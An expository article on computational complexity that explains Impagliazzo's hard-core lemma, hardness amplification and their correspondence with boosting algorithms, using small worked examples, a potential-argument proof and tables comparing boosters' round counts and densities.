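# The Hard-Core Lemma and Hardness Amplification, and Their Relation to Boosting

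## What is being made stronger: accuracy, hardness and the notation for both

Hardness amplification is a family of results in computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. These results turn a function that is slightly hard to compute into one that is extremely hard. Boosting, a machine learning technique, appears to do the opposite by building an accurate predictor from ones that barely beat guessing. The hard-core lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995, connects the two. Roughly, if every small circuit gets a yes/no function wrong on a few per cent of inputs, then there is a single, fairly large set of inputs on which every somewhat smaller circuit does little better than a coin toss. Klivans and Servedio (1999), in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*, showed that Impagliazzo's way of finding this set is a boosting algorithm.

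### Circuits and hardness

The functions considered here take a string of n bits and return a single bit, and the model of computation is the circuit. *Hardness vs. Randomness* (de Boer, 2024) gives the standard definition of a circuit as a network without loops whose nodes are either input bits or AND, OR and NOT gates, one of which serves as the output. The size s of a circuit is its number of gates, which is analogous to the running time of a program.

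A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a problem defined on strings of every length needs a separate circuit for each length. These circuits need not resemble one another, whereas a uniform algorithm is a single program for all lengths. The circuit for length n can therefore have any helpful fact about inputs of that length built in, however hard the fact is to find. Such facts are called "advice", and many proofs in this area use them.

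Lu, Tsai and Wu (2011), in *Complexity of Hard-Core Set Proofs*, call a function f δ-hard for size s if every circuit of size at most s gets it wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs. With δ = 0.01, no circuit of that size is right on more than 99 per cent of inputs. This is hardness on average, so when δ is small a circuit may still be right on almost all inputs. The definition also leaves open whether different circuits err on the same inputs, which is the question the hard-core lemma addresses.

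The scale stops at one half, because a circuit that always outputs the more common of the two answers is right at least half the time. Near that end, it is easier to use a predictor's advantage γ, which is its accuracy minus one half. A predictor with γ = 0.01 is right 51 per cent of the time. A function is extremely hard for size s when no circuit of that size has more than a tiny advantage.

The literature has no settled notation for these quantities, which makes calculations harder to check. Klivans and Servedio write γ for the advantage, as here, but ε for the mild hardness that Lu and colleagues write as δ. Lu and colleagues use ε for extreme hardness, where circuits err at least (1 − ε)/2 of the time, so their ε is 2γ. Goldreich, Nisan and Wigderson (1995), in *On Yao's XOR-Lemma*, recode the two answers as +1 and −1 and work with the correlation, the average of C(x)·f(x) over inputs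 x. This equals the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is also 2γ. The correlation is the most convenient of these measures when multiplying answers.

### Weightings, and why their density matters

Boosting and the hard-core lemma both need a way to concentrate on some inputs more than others. A measure M gives each input a weight between 0 and 1, and its density is the average weight. Drawing an input according to M means picking x with probability proportional to M(x). An ordinary set of inputs is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

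Suppose n = 3, so that there are eight inputs, and two of them have weight 1, two have weight 1/2 and four have weight 0. The weights add up to 3, so the density is 3/8. If inputs are drawn with probability proportional to their weight, each input of weight 1 has probability 1/3. This is 8/3 times its uniform probability of 1/8, and 8/3 is one over the density. In general, since no weight exceeds 1, a measure of density δ gives no input more than 1/δ times its uniform probability. A distribution that satisfies this bound is called "smooth". Conversely, dividing all the probabilities of a smooth distribution by the largest one gives a measure of density at least δ.

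Hardness on a weighting of the inputs means little unless the weighting has a minimum density. Suppose a circuit is wrong on one input in a million. It errs on every draw from a weighting concentrated entirely on those inputs, but on a set that holds 1 per cent of all inputs, it errs on average at most once in ten thousand draws. A function can therefore be hard on a dense weighting only if it already has some average-case hardness.

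### Weak learners and boosting

A weak learner receives labelled examples drawn under any chosen weighting of the inputs and returns a predictor with some advantage γ on that weighting. A strong learner reaches any requested accuracy. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant introduced the weak notion in the late 1980s and asked whether the two are equivalent. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that they are. Boosting converts a weak learner into a strong one by calling it on successive reweightings that favour the inputs on which earlier predictors did badly, then combining the predictors it returns. Running the weak learner many times on the original weighting and taking a majority vote does not work in general, and Schapire credits Kearns with a convincing argument against it. For example, a vote does not help if the learner returns the same predictor every time.

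### One input with many predictors, or one predictor with many inputs

The word "amplification" covers two operations that are easy to confuse because both take a number slightly above one half and change it by a large amount.

Amplifying accuracy combines many predictors on the same input. If 101 predictors are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 98 per cent of the time. Amplifying hardness uses many inputs instead. The task is to predict a single bit that depends on all the values f(x1), ..., f(xk), where the inputs x1, ..., xk are drawn independently. One such bit is the parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the values are 1. A predictor that is right 60 per cent of the time on one input can guess each value and report the parity of its guesses. On two inputs it succeeds when both guesses are right or both are wrong,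 which happens 0.36 + 0.16 = 52 per cent of the time. On three inputs it succeeds 50.4 per cent of the time.

Both calculations are too optimistic. Real predictors do not err independently, and if all 101 of them fail on the same 40 per cent of inputs, the majority vote is exactly as accurate as any one of them. This is why boosting has to reweight the inputs. The parity calculation covers only the strategy of guessing the function's value on each of the k inputs separately, but a clever circuit could look at all of them together. The XOR lemma, which Andrew Yao first stated, limits how well any such circuit can do.

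When people talk about reducing an error rate, they often mean rerunning a randomized algorithm on the same input and taking the most common answer. This removes errors that come from the algorithm's coin tosses, but it doesn't help on inputs where the algorithm is wrong most of the time.

### The same statement read in two directions

Klivans and Servedio note that boosting and hardness amplification "superficially" have opposite goals, since one approximates a function and the other proves that approximation is impossible. The connection becomes clear when both are stated as claims about circuits. Let s and s′ be circuit sizes with s′ < s.

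- Hardness form: if every circuit of size s errs on at least a fraction δ of all inputs, then there is a measure of density at least δ on which no circuit of size s′ has advantage above γ.
- Boosting form: if on every measure of density at least δ some circuit of size s′ has advantage above γ, then some circuit of size s errs on fewer than a fraction δ of all inputs.

These two statements are contrapositives, so they are equivalent. If no measure is hard for every small circuit, then every measure has some small circuit that does well on it. Rubinfeld and Forbes (2012) conclude in *Lecture 21* that a function that is slightly hard to compute is very hard on some distribution.

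Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024), in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting*, match the parts of the hard-core lemma to those of boosting. The dense sets correspond to smooth distributions, the circuits of size s′ to the weak predictors, and the circuit of size s to the accurate predictor that boosting assembles. This correspondence also explains why s′ is much smaller than s in the known proofs. The accurate circuit contains many circuits of size s′, and its total size must stay within s.

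The match is imperfect in two ways that matter in practice. First, a weak learner has to find its predictor from examples, and in learning theory it has to do so quickly, whereas the hardness form needs only that a good circuit exists. Boosting as an algorithm therefore gives more than the statement about circuits. The second difference is density. A boosting algorithm that can put most of its weight on a few inputs still yields a hard distribution by the same logic, but that distribution may be concentrated on those inputs. To get a dense one, Klivans and Servedio need boosters whose reweightings stay smooth.

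### Why anyone wants a hard function

Hard functions can be used to build pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that no observer with bounded resources can tell from a truly random string. The simplest construction takes a random x and appends the bit f(x). Suppose f is only mildly hard, and some small circuit predicts it 99 per cent of the time. An observer can run that circuit on x and compare the result with the last bit. The two agree 99 per cent of the time on the generator's output but only half the time on a truly random string, so the generator fails. The construction needs a function on which no predictor with bounded resources does much better than guessing.

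Lu and colleagues give this as the reason hardness amplification matters for derandomization, the project of replacing the coin tosses in algorithms with deterministic computation. The best-known result in derandomization is by Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson. As Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan (2000) state it in *Pseudorandom generators without the XOR Lemma*, if some decision problem is solvable in time 2^O(n) but needs circuits of size 2^Ω(n), then P = BPP. P = BPP means that every yes/no problem that a fast randomized algorithm can solve also has a fast deterministic algorithm.

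Cryptography also needs hardness, but in a different form. A one-way function is easy to evaluate and hard to invert. The textbook chapter *The Bright Side of Hardness* explains how to get from functions that are mildly hard to invert to functions that are strongly hard to invert, then to bits that are very hard to predict, called hard-core predicates, and finally to general-purpose pseudorandom generators. Goldreich and colleagues warn that a hard-core predicate is different from a hard-core set, which is a subset of inputs. Amplification can start only once mild average-case hardness has been supplied or assumed. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* (2006) describes it as a major open question whether P ≠ NP would be enough to make some problems in NP hard on average.

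### How the two subjects met

Yao's 1982 paper on trapdoor functions is usually cited for the XOR lemma but does not contain it. Goldreich and colleagues report that Yao presented the lemma in talks, in the setting of one-way functions, and that Leonid Levin published the first proof in 1987, for that setting only. Other researchers then used the lemma for arbitrary functions, wrongly believing that a proof had been published. The blog essay *the role of amplifiers in science* (2009) concludes, "No doubt that Andy had a proof, but the details were done later on."

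Schapire's 1990 paper already contains a hardness theorem, in a late section. Suppose that for every distribution on the inputs, some polynomial-size circuit has a small advantage in predicting f. Then a procedure that searches through all circuits of that size is a very slow but valid weak learner, and Schapire's construction boosts it. The size of the boosted predictor grows only with the logarithm of one over the permitted error, so the error can be pushed below 2^−n while the circuit stays polynomial in size. Since 2^−n is the weight of a single input, the circuit then computes f correctly on every input. It follows that if a function has no polynomial-size circuits, there are distributions on which such circuits cannot beat guessing by a noticeable margin.

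Schapire's result is the hard-core idea without the density. He assumed only that circuits fail on some input, so the hard distribution may sit on very few inputs. In 1995 Impagliazzo assumed that circuits fail on a fraction δ of inputs and obtained a hard measure of density at least δ, which was enough for a new proof of the XOR lemma. His paper and the boosting papers were not connected until 1999, when Klivans and Servedio compared the two constructions. They credited Schapire with first observing that boosting implies a hard distribution, and they used boosting algorithms to improve Impagliazzo's circuit size.

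### What to settle before combining anything

Turning a weak guarantee into a strong one requires establishing four things, preferably in order, because the way to combine the parts depends on the other three.

Boosting requires a predictor whose accuracy exceeds one half by some margin, and beating random guessing does not always ensure this. Schapire gives the example of a function with three values, 0, 1 and 2, where it is easy to tell when the value is 2 but infeasible to tell 0 from 1. A predictor that identifies every 2 and otherwise tosses a coin between 0 and 1 is right at least half the time on any distribution. This is far above the one third expected from random guessing, but boosting cannot improve it.

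Boosting needs an advantage on every weighting of the inputs it might use, or at least on every dense one. An advantage under the uniform distribution alone is not enough. Kearns and Valiant showed that monotone functions, whose value never drops from 1 to 0 when an input bit rises from 0 to 1, are weakly but not strongly learnable under the uniform distribution.

A hardness claim holds against a class of opponents, such as circuits of size s, and amplification usually gives a claim against a weaker class. The kind of opponent matters as much as its size. Goldreich and colleagues could extend Levin's proof of the XOR lemma from circuits to uniform algorithms, given a way to sample labelled inputs, but in the 1990s they knew of no way to do the same for Impagliazzo's proof.

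A vote works well for combining many predictors' outputs on one input, and parity works well for combining a function's values on many inputs. A bad choice of combining function can remove the hardness altogether. For example, suppose a function is 1 half the time, and consider the AND of its values on ten independent inputs. The AND is 0 in all but one case in 1,024, so a circuit that always outputs 0 is right 99.9 per cent of the time, however hard the original function was.

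## Locating the hardness in one fixed set of inputs

For a single circuit, it is easy to find a fairly large set of inputs on which it does no better than a coin toss. If the circuit is wrong on 1 per cent of all inputs, those inputs and an equal number on which it is right form a set containing 2 per cent of all inputs. The circuit is right on exactly half of this set. Kumar (2025), in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, starts from this construction and asks whether one set could work for every circuit at once. Impagliazzo had shown in *Hard-core distributions for somewhat hard problems* (1995) that one can, provided the circuits are smaller than those in the hardness assumption.

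### The lemma and its parameters

Impagliazzo's lemma applies to a function f on n-bit strings that is δ-hard for size s. For any advantage γ between 0 and 1/2, there is a measure M of density at least δ such that no circuit of size s′ computes f correctly with probability above 1/2 + γ on inputs drawn according to M, where s′ is a constant times γ²δ²s. Such a measure is called hard-core, and a set with the same property is called a hard-core set.

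The loss in size can be large. With δ = γ = 0.01, the factor γ²δ² is one in a hundred million, so, ignoring the constant, hardness against circuits of a trillion gates yields a measure that is hard for circuits of about ten thousand gates. Later proofs lose less. Barak, Hardt and Kale, in *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections*, keep the density at δ and raise s′ to about γ²s/log(1/δ). Holenstein (2004), in *Key Agreement from Weak Bit Agreement*, doubles the density to 2δ, with s′ about γ²s/n. The doubling is easy to miss because he writes the mild hardness as δ/2 and the density of the set as δ.

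The lemma also holds for classes of predictors other than circuits. In *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026) state that for any class of predictors and any distribution on the inputs, at least one of two cases holds. In the easy case, the vote of some O(log(1/δ)/γ²) predictors from the class is right on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs. In the hard case, there is a measure of density at least 2δ on which no predictor in the class has advantage above γ.

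All these versions guarantee only that a hard-core measure exists. Small circuits may be unable to recognise which inputs have high weight, and f need not be easy on the remaining inputs. There can also be many hard-core sets. If f is a random function, almost any large set of inputs is hard-core.

### Changing the order of the quantifiers

The construction for a single circuit shows that each circuit has its own hard set. The lemma proves the much stronger claim that one set is hard for every circuit. Every student in a class may find some exam question difficult even if no single question is difficult for all of them.

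By itself, the definition of δ-hardness with δ = 0.01 allows a hundred circuits to each be wrong on a different 1 per cent of the inputs, with no overlap. Ninety-nine of the hundred would then be right on any given input.

The assumption about larger circuits prevents the errors of small circuits from being this scattered. At most one of any three of those hundred circuits is wrong on a given input, so the majority vote of the three is right on every input. If each has size s′, the vote uses 3s′ gates plus a few more to count the answers. When s is at least that large, the vote is a circuit of size s that never errs, which contradicts the assumption that every such circuit errs on at least 1 per cent of inputs. The lemma extends the argument to errors that overlap only partly, and its proof either builds the hard measure by boosting or shows that it exists by a minimax argument.

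### Ten inputs and a hard pair

Two predictors can err on different inputs and still share a hard set. Suppose there are ten inputs and both predictors are right on the same eight. The other two inputs are a, where the right answer is 1, and b, where it is 0. Predictor 1 answers 1 on both, so it errs only on b. Predictor 2 answers 0 on both, so it errs only on a.

Each of the two predictors errs on one input in ten, so δ = 0.1. One errs on a and the other on b, so each is right on exactly half of the set {a, b} and has no advantage over random guessing there. This hard-core set has density 20 per cent, or 2δ.

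No combination of the two outputs does better than either predictor alone. The predictors answer 1 and 0, respectively, on both a and b, so a fixed rule for combining their answers gives the same final answer on both inputs and is wrong on one of them. Because the predictors disagree only on a and b, their disagreement shows that the input is one of these two, but not which one. A rule that tosses a coin when they disagree still gets one of the two wrong on average.

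This limit applies to rules that see only the outputs, because a rule that could also inspect the input might tell a from b. Holenstein's version of the lemma covers both situations, because its circuit receives a value g(x) computed from the input x, which may or may not reveal x. In his application, x stands for the random bits two parties use in a protocol, f(x) is the bit they agree on, and g(x) is the conversation an eavesdropper overhears. If two choices of random bits lead to the same conversation but different agreed bits, the eavesdropper cannot tell them apart, however much computing power she has.

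### Three inputs and no hard set

A majority vote can also remove errors that predictors make on different inputs. Suppose there are three inputs and three predictors, and each predictor is wrong on exactly one input, a different one for each. Each predictor is wrong a third of the time, which is much worse than in the ten-input example. But only one predictor is wrong on any given input, so the majority vote is always right.

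These predictors have no hard-core set. On all three inputs together, each is right two thirds of the time. Any smaller set leaves out some input, and the predictor that errs only on that input is always right within the set. Weighting the inputs doesn't help. If input i has probability p_i, predictor i is right with probability 1 − p_i. The smallest of the three probabilities is at most 1/3, so under every weighting some predictor is right at least two thirds of the time, an advantage of at least 1/6 over random guessing.

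The two examples differ in how many predictors are right on each input. In the ten-input example, only half of the predictors are right on a and b, so a majority vote ties there. In the three-input example, two thirds are right on every input. The accuracy of the individual predictors is a poor guide to whether a majority vote will work. Suppose we add a third predictor to the ten-input example that is right on a and b but wrong on the other eight inputs. It is right only 20 per cent of the time, but now exactly two of the three predictors are right on every input, so the majority vote makes no errors and {a, b} is no longer a hard-core set. No other set replaces it, because on any weighting of the inputs at least one of the three predictors is right at least two thirds of the time.

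The three-input example also shows why the lemma has to assume hardness against larger circuits than those its conclusion covers. Each of the three predictors errs on a third of the inputs, so the function is mildly hard for each of them, yet there is no hard-core set. The function is not hard for the majority vote of the three, which is a slightly larger predictor.

### Why the density is 2δ and cannot be much more

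Impagliazzo proved his lemma with density δ, although the construction for a single circuit gives a set of density 2δ. Holenstein showed that 2δ can also be achieved for all small circuits at once. This is optimal because a predictor that errs half the time on a set of density 2δ already has an overall error of δ, as Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) explain in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*.

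Suppose that some circuit of size at most s′ errs on exactly a fraction δ of all inputs, and let S be a set of density d. The circuit's errors make up at most δ/d of S, even if they all fall inside it. For S to be hard-core with advantage γ, the circuit must err on at least a fraction 1/2 − γ of S. So δ/d ≥ 1/2 − γ, which gives d ≤ 2δ/(1 − 2γ). With δ = γ = 0.01, the limit is about 2.04 per cent. On a set that holds 3 per cent of all inputs, this circuit would be right at least two thirds of the time.

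The limit applies only if a small circuit with error close to δ exists. When f is harder for small circuits than the lemma requires, the hard-core set can be larger, and for a randomly chosen function it can be the set of all inputs. For an example that does reach the limit, let f(x) equal a randomly chosen function when the first five bits of x are all 0, and let it be 0 otherwise. The random part makes up 1/32 of the inputs. A circuit that always answers 0 errs on about half of that part, or 1/64 of all inputs, and no circuit of moderate size does noticeably better. So δ is about 1/64, and the random part is a hard-core set of density 2δ. Since f is 0 on all other inputs, adding many of them to the set would give a circuit an advantage.

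The doubled density also makes the lemma almost reversible. If no circuit of size s′ has advantage above γ on a set of density 2δ, then every such circuit errs on at least (1 − 2γ)δ of all inputs. With δ = γ = 0.01, that is 0.98 per cent of all inputs, close to the original 1 per cent, though the bound holds only for smaller circuits. A set of density δ would guarantee an error of only 0.49 per cent. Gopalan and colleagues trace the factor of 2 to the relation between the plain error rate and the hinge loss, a measure of error used in training machine-learning models.

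Holenstein needed the exact factor for a problem in cryptography. Two parties run a protocol over a channel that an eavesdropper can read, and each ends up with a bit. The bits are equal with probability (1 + ε)/2, and when they are, no efficient eavesdropper can predict the shared bit with accuracy above 1 − δ. Holenstein proved that for constant δ and ε, the parties can turn any such protocol into a secure key agreement protocol if and only if 2δ > (1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

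If the two bits agree 80 per cent of the time, then ε is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.25, so the eavesdropper's accuracy has to stay below 87.5 per cent. Holenstein's proof treats the shared bit as completely hidden on the hard-core set, so the size of that set determines the threshold. The same argument with a set of density δ would work only if the eavesdropper's accuracy stayed below 75 per cent. He notes that bootstrapping the older version of the lemma also gives nearly the same set size, but that his proof is more direct.

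### From a weighting to a set

Many proofs produce a hard-core measure and then turn it into a set. This second step can fail when there are only a few inputs. Suppose there are five inputs, e and four others. Four predictors are each right only on e and one other input, which is different for each predictor. Four more predictors give the opposite answers. Let e have weight 1 and each other input have weight 1/2, for a total weight of 3. Each of the first four predictors is right on a weight of 1 + 1/2, exactly half the total, and so is its opposite. None of the eight therefore has any advantage on this measure.

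No set of these inputs is as hard as the weighting. The hardest is the set of all five, where each original predictor is right on two inputs and its opposite is right on three, for an advantage of 0.1. But suppose each input comes in two copies and the predictors treat both copies alike. Then keeping both copies of e and one copy of each other input gives a set of six inputs on which every predictor is right exactly three times. With enough inputs, a set can approximate a weighting by including some inputs and leaving out others.

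A careless choice of set might favour some circuit, since circuits can do better on some groups of inputs than on others. Choosing at random makes this unlikely. The standard method is to include each input x in the set independently, with probability M(x). The expected size of the set is then the density of M times 2^n. For any fixed circuit, the expected number of inputs in the set that it gets right is the total weight under M of all the inputs it gets right. Dividing this number by the expected size of the set gives the circuit's accuracy on M.

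Both quantities are sums of many independent random choices, so by Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds they are rarely far from their expected values. Holenstein uses these bounds to show that, if the measure M has density δ, a given circuit's accuracy on the random set differs from its accuracy on M by γ or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2^n·γ²δ²/32).

The set has to work for every small circuit, and Holenstein puts the number of circuits of size s′ at fewer than 2^(ns′). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them deviates is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is small as long as ns′ is well below 2^n·γ²δ². For sizes up to 2^n·γ²δ²/(64n), Holenstein bounds the total probability of failure by 2^(−2^n·γ²δ²/64). Since this is less than 1, at least one set works for all the circuits, and when 2^n·γ²δ²/64 is large, nearly every randomly chosen set does.

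The random set may be slightly smaller than expected. In Holenstein's calculation the shortfall is at most a fraction γδ/4, or one part in 40,000 when both parameters are 0.01. Adding arbitrary inputs to make up the difference barely changes a circuit's accuracy on the set. The main loss is that the bound on the advantage doubles. Rubinfeld and Forbes start with a measure on which the advantage is at most half the target and end with a set on which it is at most the target. Klivans and Servedio describe the same doubling.

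The number of inputs this needs depends heavily on δ and γ. When both are 0.01 and inputs have 40 bits, Holenstein's bound covers only circuits of four gates, even though there are about a trillion inputs. At 59 bits, it covers circuits of about 1.5 million gates. Each additional bit nearly doubles the circuit size covered, so the requirement hardly matters in complexity theory, where n can grow. The requirement also excludes little in principle, since every function on n bits has a circuit of size about 2^n/n, so no function can be hard for much larger circuits.

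The requirement is more serious for a fixed list of examples. With only 1,000 predictors to defeat and δ = γ = 0.1, the same bound guarantees that the random choice can produce a good set only if the list has at least about 2.4 million inputs. A list of a few thousand may still contain a good set, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. Keeping the weights avoids the problem. Holenstein remarks that his own application could have used measures throughout, and that he converted to sets because they are often more intuitive to work with.

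## Building the hard-core set by boosting

Impagliazzo's original proof constructs a hard-core measure by adjusting the weights of the inputs round by round, and this measure can then be rounded to a set. Klivans and Servedio wrote the proof out as the following algorithm.

### The procedure

The procedure takes a target density δ, an advantage γ and a circuit size s′. It keeps a list of circuits and, for every input x, a weight M(x) and a lead N(x). The lead is the number of circuits on the list that are right on x minus the number that are wrong.

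1. Start with an empty list, and give every input a lead of 0 and a weight of 1.
2. Look for a circuit of size at most s′ that is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ on inputs drawn according to M. If there is none, stop.
3. Add the circuit to the list. Raise N(x) by 1 wherever it is right and lower N(x) by 1 wherever it is wrong.
4. Recompute the weights. M(x) is 1 if the lead is zero or negative, 1 − γδN(x) if the lead is between 0 and 1/(γδ), and 0 if the lead is larger.
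5. If the density of M is now below δ, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, each unit of lead reduces an input's weight by 0.005, so the weight is zero once the lead reaches 200. The input regains weight if later circuits get it wrong.

Step 2 could take an extremely long time, since it may involve trying every circuit of size s′. This doesn't matter here because we only need to prove that a hard-core measure exists.

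If the procedure stops at step 2, the current measure is hard-core, because no circuit of size s′ has advantage γ on it and its density is at least δ. If the density were below δ, step 5 would have ended the run.

If the procedure stops at step 5, the majority vote of the list is accurate. The vote can be wrong on x only if at least half the circuits are wrong there. In that case the lead is zero or negative, so x has weight 1. The density is at least the fraction of inputs with weight 1, so the vote is wrong on less than a δ fraction of inputs. But f is δ-hard for size s, so this cannot happen if the vote fits into s gates. It remains to show that the procedure stops soon enough for the vote to fit.

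### Two runs by hand

In the earlier example with ten inputs, predictor 1 errs only on b and predictor 2 errs only on a. With γ = δ = 0.1, each unit of lead lowers a weight by 0.01. In each round, the procedure adds the more accurate predictor, or predictor 1 if they tie.

| Round | Weight of each of the eight | Weight of a | Weight of b | Accuracy of predictor 1 | Accuracy of predictor 2 | Added |
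|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 89.9% | 90.0% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 89.8% | 89.8% | 1 |
| 95 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 59.7% | 59.7% | none |

Input a loses a little weight in round 1, when predictor 1 gets it right, and regains it in round 2, when predictor 2 gets it wrong. The eight easy inputs each lose 0.01 of weight in every round. After 94 rounds neither predictor reaches 60 per cent accuracy, so the procedure stops at step 2. The final measure has density 24.8 per cent, and about four fifths of its weight is on the hard pair, a and b.

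The example with three inputs and three predictors, each wrong on a different input, ends the other way. After three rounds the list contains each predictor once, and its majority vote is right on every input. But every lead is only 1, so every weight is still 0.99 and the procedure continues. With γ = δ = 0.1, the density first falls below 0.1 after 271 rounds. The stopping rule is conservative because it depends on the size of the leads, which can be small even when the vote is accurate. Someone who only wanted an accurate predictor could test the vote after each round and stop after the third.

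### Why the procedure must stop

The proof is a potential argument. It bounds one quantity from above and below, and the bounds conflict if the procedure runs for too long. Rubinfeld and Forbes present the proof as a sum over a large table.

Suppose the procedure has completed T rounds, and the density was at least δ at the start of each. Let M_t(x) be the weight of x at the start of round t, and let R_t(x) be +1 if the circuit added in round t is right on x and −1 if it is wrong. The table has a row for each of the 2^n inputs and a column for each round, and the entry for input x and round t is R_t(x)·M_t(x).

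The column for round t sums to the weight on which the new circuit is right minus the weight on which it is wrong. The circuit is right on at least a 1/2 + γ fraction of the total weight and wrong on at most 1/2 − γ, so the difference is at least 2γ times the total. Since the total weight is at least δ·2^n, each column sums to at least 2γδ·2^n, and all T columns together sum to at least 2γδT·2^n.

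To bound a row, we fix an input x and track its lead, which starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 in each round. When the lead rises from k to k + 1, the entry for that round is the weight of an input with lead k. When the lead falls from k + 1 to k, the entry is minus the weight of an input with lead k + 1.

We pair each rise from k to k + 1 with a fall from k + 1 to k. Each pair contributes the weight at floor k minus the weight at floor k + 1, which is at most γδ. There are at most T/2 pairs, so together they contribute at most γδT/2 to the row.

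Some moves may have no partner. An elevator that has gone up from floor k to floor k + 1 must come back down before it goes up from k again, so the numbers of rises and falls between two neighbouring floors differ by at most one. The unpaired moves all lead from floor 0 towards the floor where the elevator ends. If it ends below 0, the unpaired moves are all falls and only reduce the sum. If it ends above 0, there is one unpaired rise from each floor from 0 up to the one just below where it ends. Each contributes at most 1, and those from floor 1/(γδ) upwards contribute nothing because the weight there is 0. The unpaired moves therefore contribute at most 1/(γδ).

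Each of the 2^n rows thus adds up to at most 1/(γδ) + γδT/2. The row and column totals are the same number, so after dividing by 2^n:

- 2γδT ≤ 1/(γδ) + γδT/2
- (3/2)·γδT ≤ 1/(γδ)
- T ≤ 2/(3γ²δ²)

With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the procedure stops within 26,667 rounds. Klivans and Servedio give the order of magnitude as 1/(γ²δ²), which is 40,000 if the constant is ignored. The two small examples took 94 and 271 rounds, far fewer than their bound of about 6,667.

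One factor of 1/(γδ) comes from the row sums, which can reach about 1/(γδ) because an input keeps some weight until its lead reaches that value. The other comes from the rounds, each of which is guaranteed to add only about γδ per input to the table, because the density may be as low as δ.

Lowering the weights faster improves the bound on T only up to a point. If each unit of lead lowers an input's weight by w instead of γδ, the same calculation gives T ≤ 1/(w(2γδ − w/2)). This bound is smallest at w = 2γδ, where it is 1/(2γ²δ²), or 20,000 rounds in the example. At w = 4γδ the calculation gives no bound, because the paired moves can contribute as much as the columns guarantee.

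Rubinfeld and Forbes in effect use the best value of w, but their formula looks different because they define γ so that accuracy is 1/2 + γ/2, which makes their γ twice the one used here. Their inequalities give T ≤ 2/(γδ)². For a circuit with 60 per cent accuracy and δ = 0.05, their γ is 0.2 and the bound is 20,000. Using this report's value of γ, 0.1, in their formula would wrongly give 80,000.

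### The size of the final circuit

The vote contains T circuits of size s′, plus a number of gates proportional to T to count their answers. It fits into s gates if s′ is slightly smaller than s/T. If f is hard for circuits of a billion gates, then with 26,667 rounds the measure is hard-core for circuits of about 37,500 gates. The number of rounds therefore determines how much hardness the lemma loses.

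### Translating between the two subjects

Impagliazzo's procedure has the form of a boosting algorithm, and the two match part by part.

| Boosting | Hard-core construction |
|---|---|
| Function to learn | Function f, assumed δ-hard for size s |
| Distribution used in a round | Current measure, divided by its total weight |
| Predictor returned by the weak learner | Circuit of size s′ with advantage γ on the current measure |
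| Limit of 1/δ on how far a probability may exceed the uniform one | Density of at least δ |
| Permitted error of the final predictor | Mild hardness δ |
| Number of rounds T | Approximate factor by which the circuit size shrinks, s/s′ |
| Final predictor | Circuit that would contradict the hardness of f |
| Weak learner with nothing to return | Hard-core measure found |

The last row shows the main difference in outlook. Boosting assumes that the weak learner succeeds, whereas in the hard-core construction its failure is the result to be proved.

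Klivans and Servedio used the correspondence to prove a theorem about any booster that runs for T rounds, gives no input more than b times its uniform probability, and combines its predictors with r extra gates. If f is δ-hard for size s and the booster is set to reach error δ, then f has a hard-core measure of density at least 1/b for circuits of size (s − r)/T.

If no such measure existed, circuits of size s′ could serve as the weak hypotheses. The booster would then produce a circuit of at most r + T·s′ gates that errs on at most δ of all inputs, contradicting the hardness of f.

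Two properties of a booster therefore determine how good a hard-core measure it yields. It must keep its weights bounded, because a large b means a low density. Its final predictor must also have low complexity, which requires few rounds and a simple rule for combining the predictors. The booster's own running time does not matter. Since one successful run is enough for the contradiction, a randomized booster needs only a nonzero chance of keeping its distributions bounded and producing an accurate predictor in the same run.

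### Fewer rounds

Earlier boosting algorithms needed far fewer rounds than Impagliazzo's but bounded the weights less tightly. Klivans and Servedio looked at two by Yoav Freund. Boost-by-majority takes about log(1/δ)/γ² rounds but may give an input about 1/δ² times its uniform probability. Freund's later filtering booster takes about as many rounds and limits an input to about log(1/δ)/(γδ) times its uniform probability, a bound that worsens as γ shrinks.

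Klivans and Servedio then combined the two boosters. Boost-by-majority first raises the accuracy from 1/2 + γ to 3/4. Its weights exceed uniform weights by at most a constant factor, because the permitted error is 1/4 rather than δ. The filtering booster then uses the result as a weak predictor with advantage 1/4, so its weight bound does not depend on γ. The weight bounds of the two stages multiply to about log(1/δ)/δ, and the round counts multiply to about log(1/δ)/γ².

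The table ignores constant factors and uses natural logarithms.

| Construction | Rounds | Density | Rounds for δ = 0.05, γ = 0.1 | Density for the same values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impagliazzo | 1/(γ²δ²) | δ | 40,000 | 0.05 |
| Boost-by-majority | log(1/δ)/γ² | δ² | 300 | 0.0025 |
| Filtering booster | log(1/δ)/γ² | γδ/log(1/δ) | 300 | 0.0017 |
| Combined booster | log(1/δ)/γ² | δ/log(1/δ) | 300 | 0.017 |
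| Barak and colleagues | log(1/δ)/γ² | δ | 300 | 0.05 |

The combined booster thus cuts the number of rounds by a factor of more than a hundred, but its measure is only about a third as dense as Impagliazzo's, and its final predictor is a majority of majorities. Kale's *Boosting and hard-core set constructions* (2007) matched these parameters with a simpler booster. Barak and colleagues then removed the loss in density and needed only a single majority vote.

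Part of the saving comes from reducing the weight of easy inputs faster. In Impagliazzo's procedure with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the right answers on an input must outnumber the wrong ones by 190 before its weight falls to one twentieth. Barak and colleagues multiply the weight by 1 − γ after each right answer, so 29 right answers are enough if we ignore the correction that keeps the density at δ.

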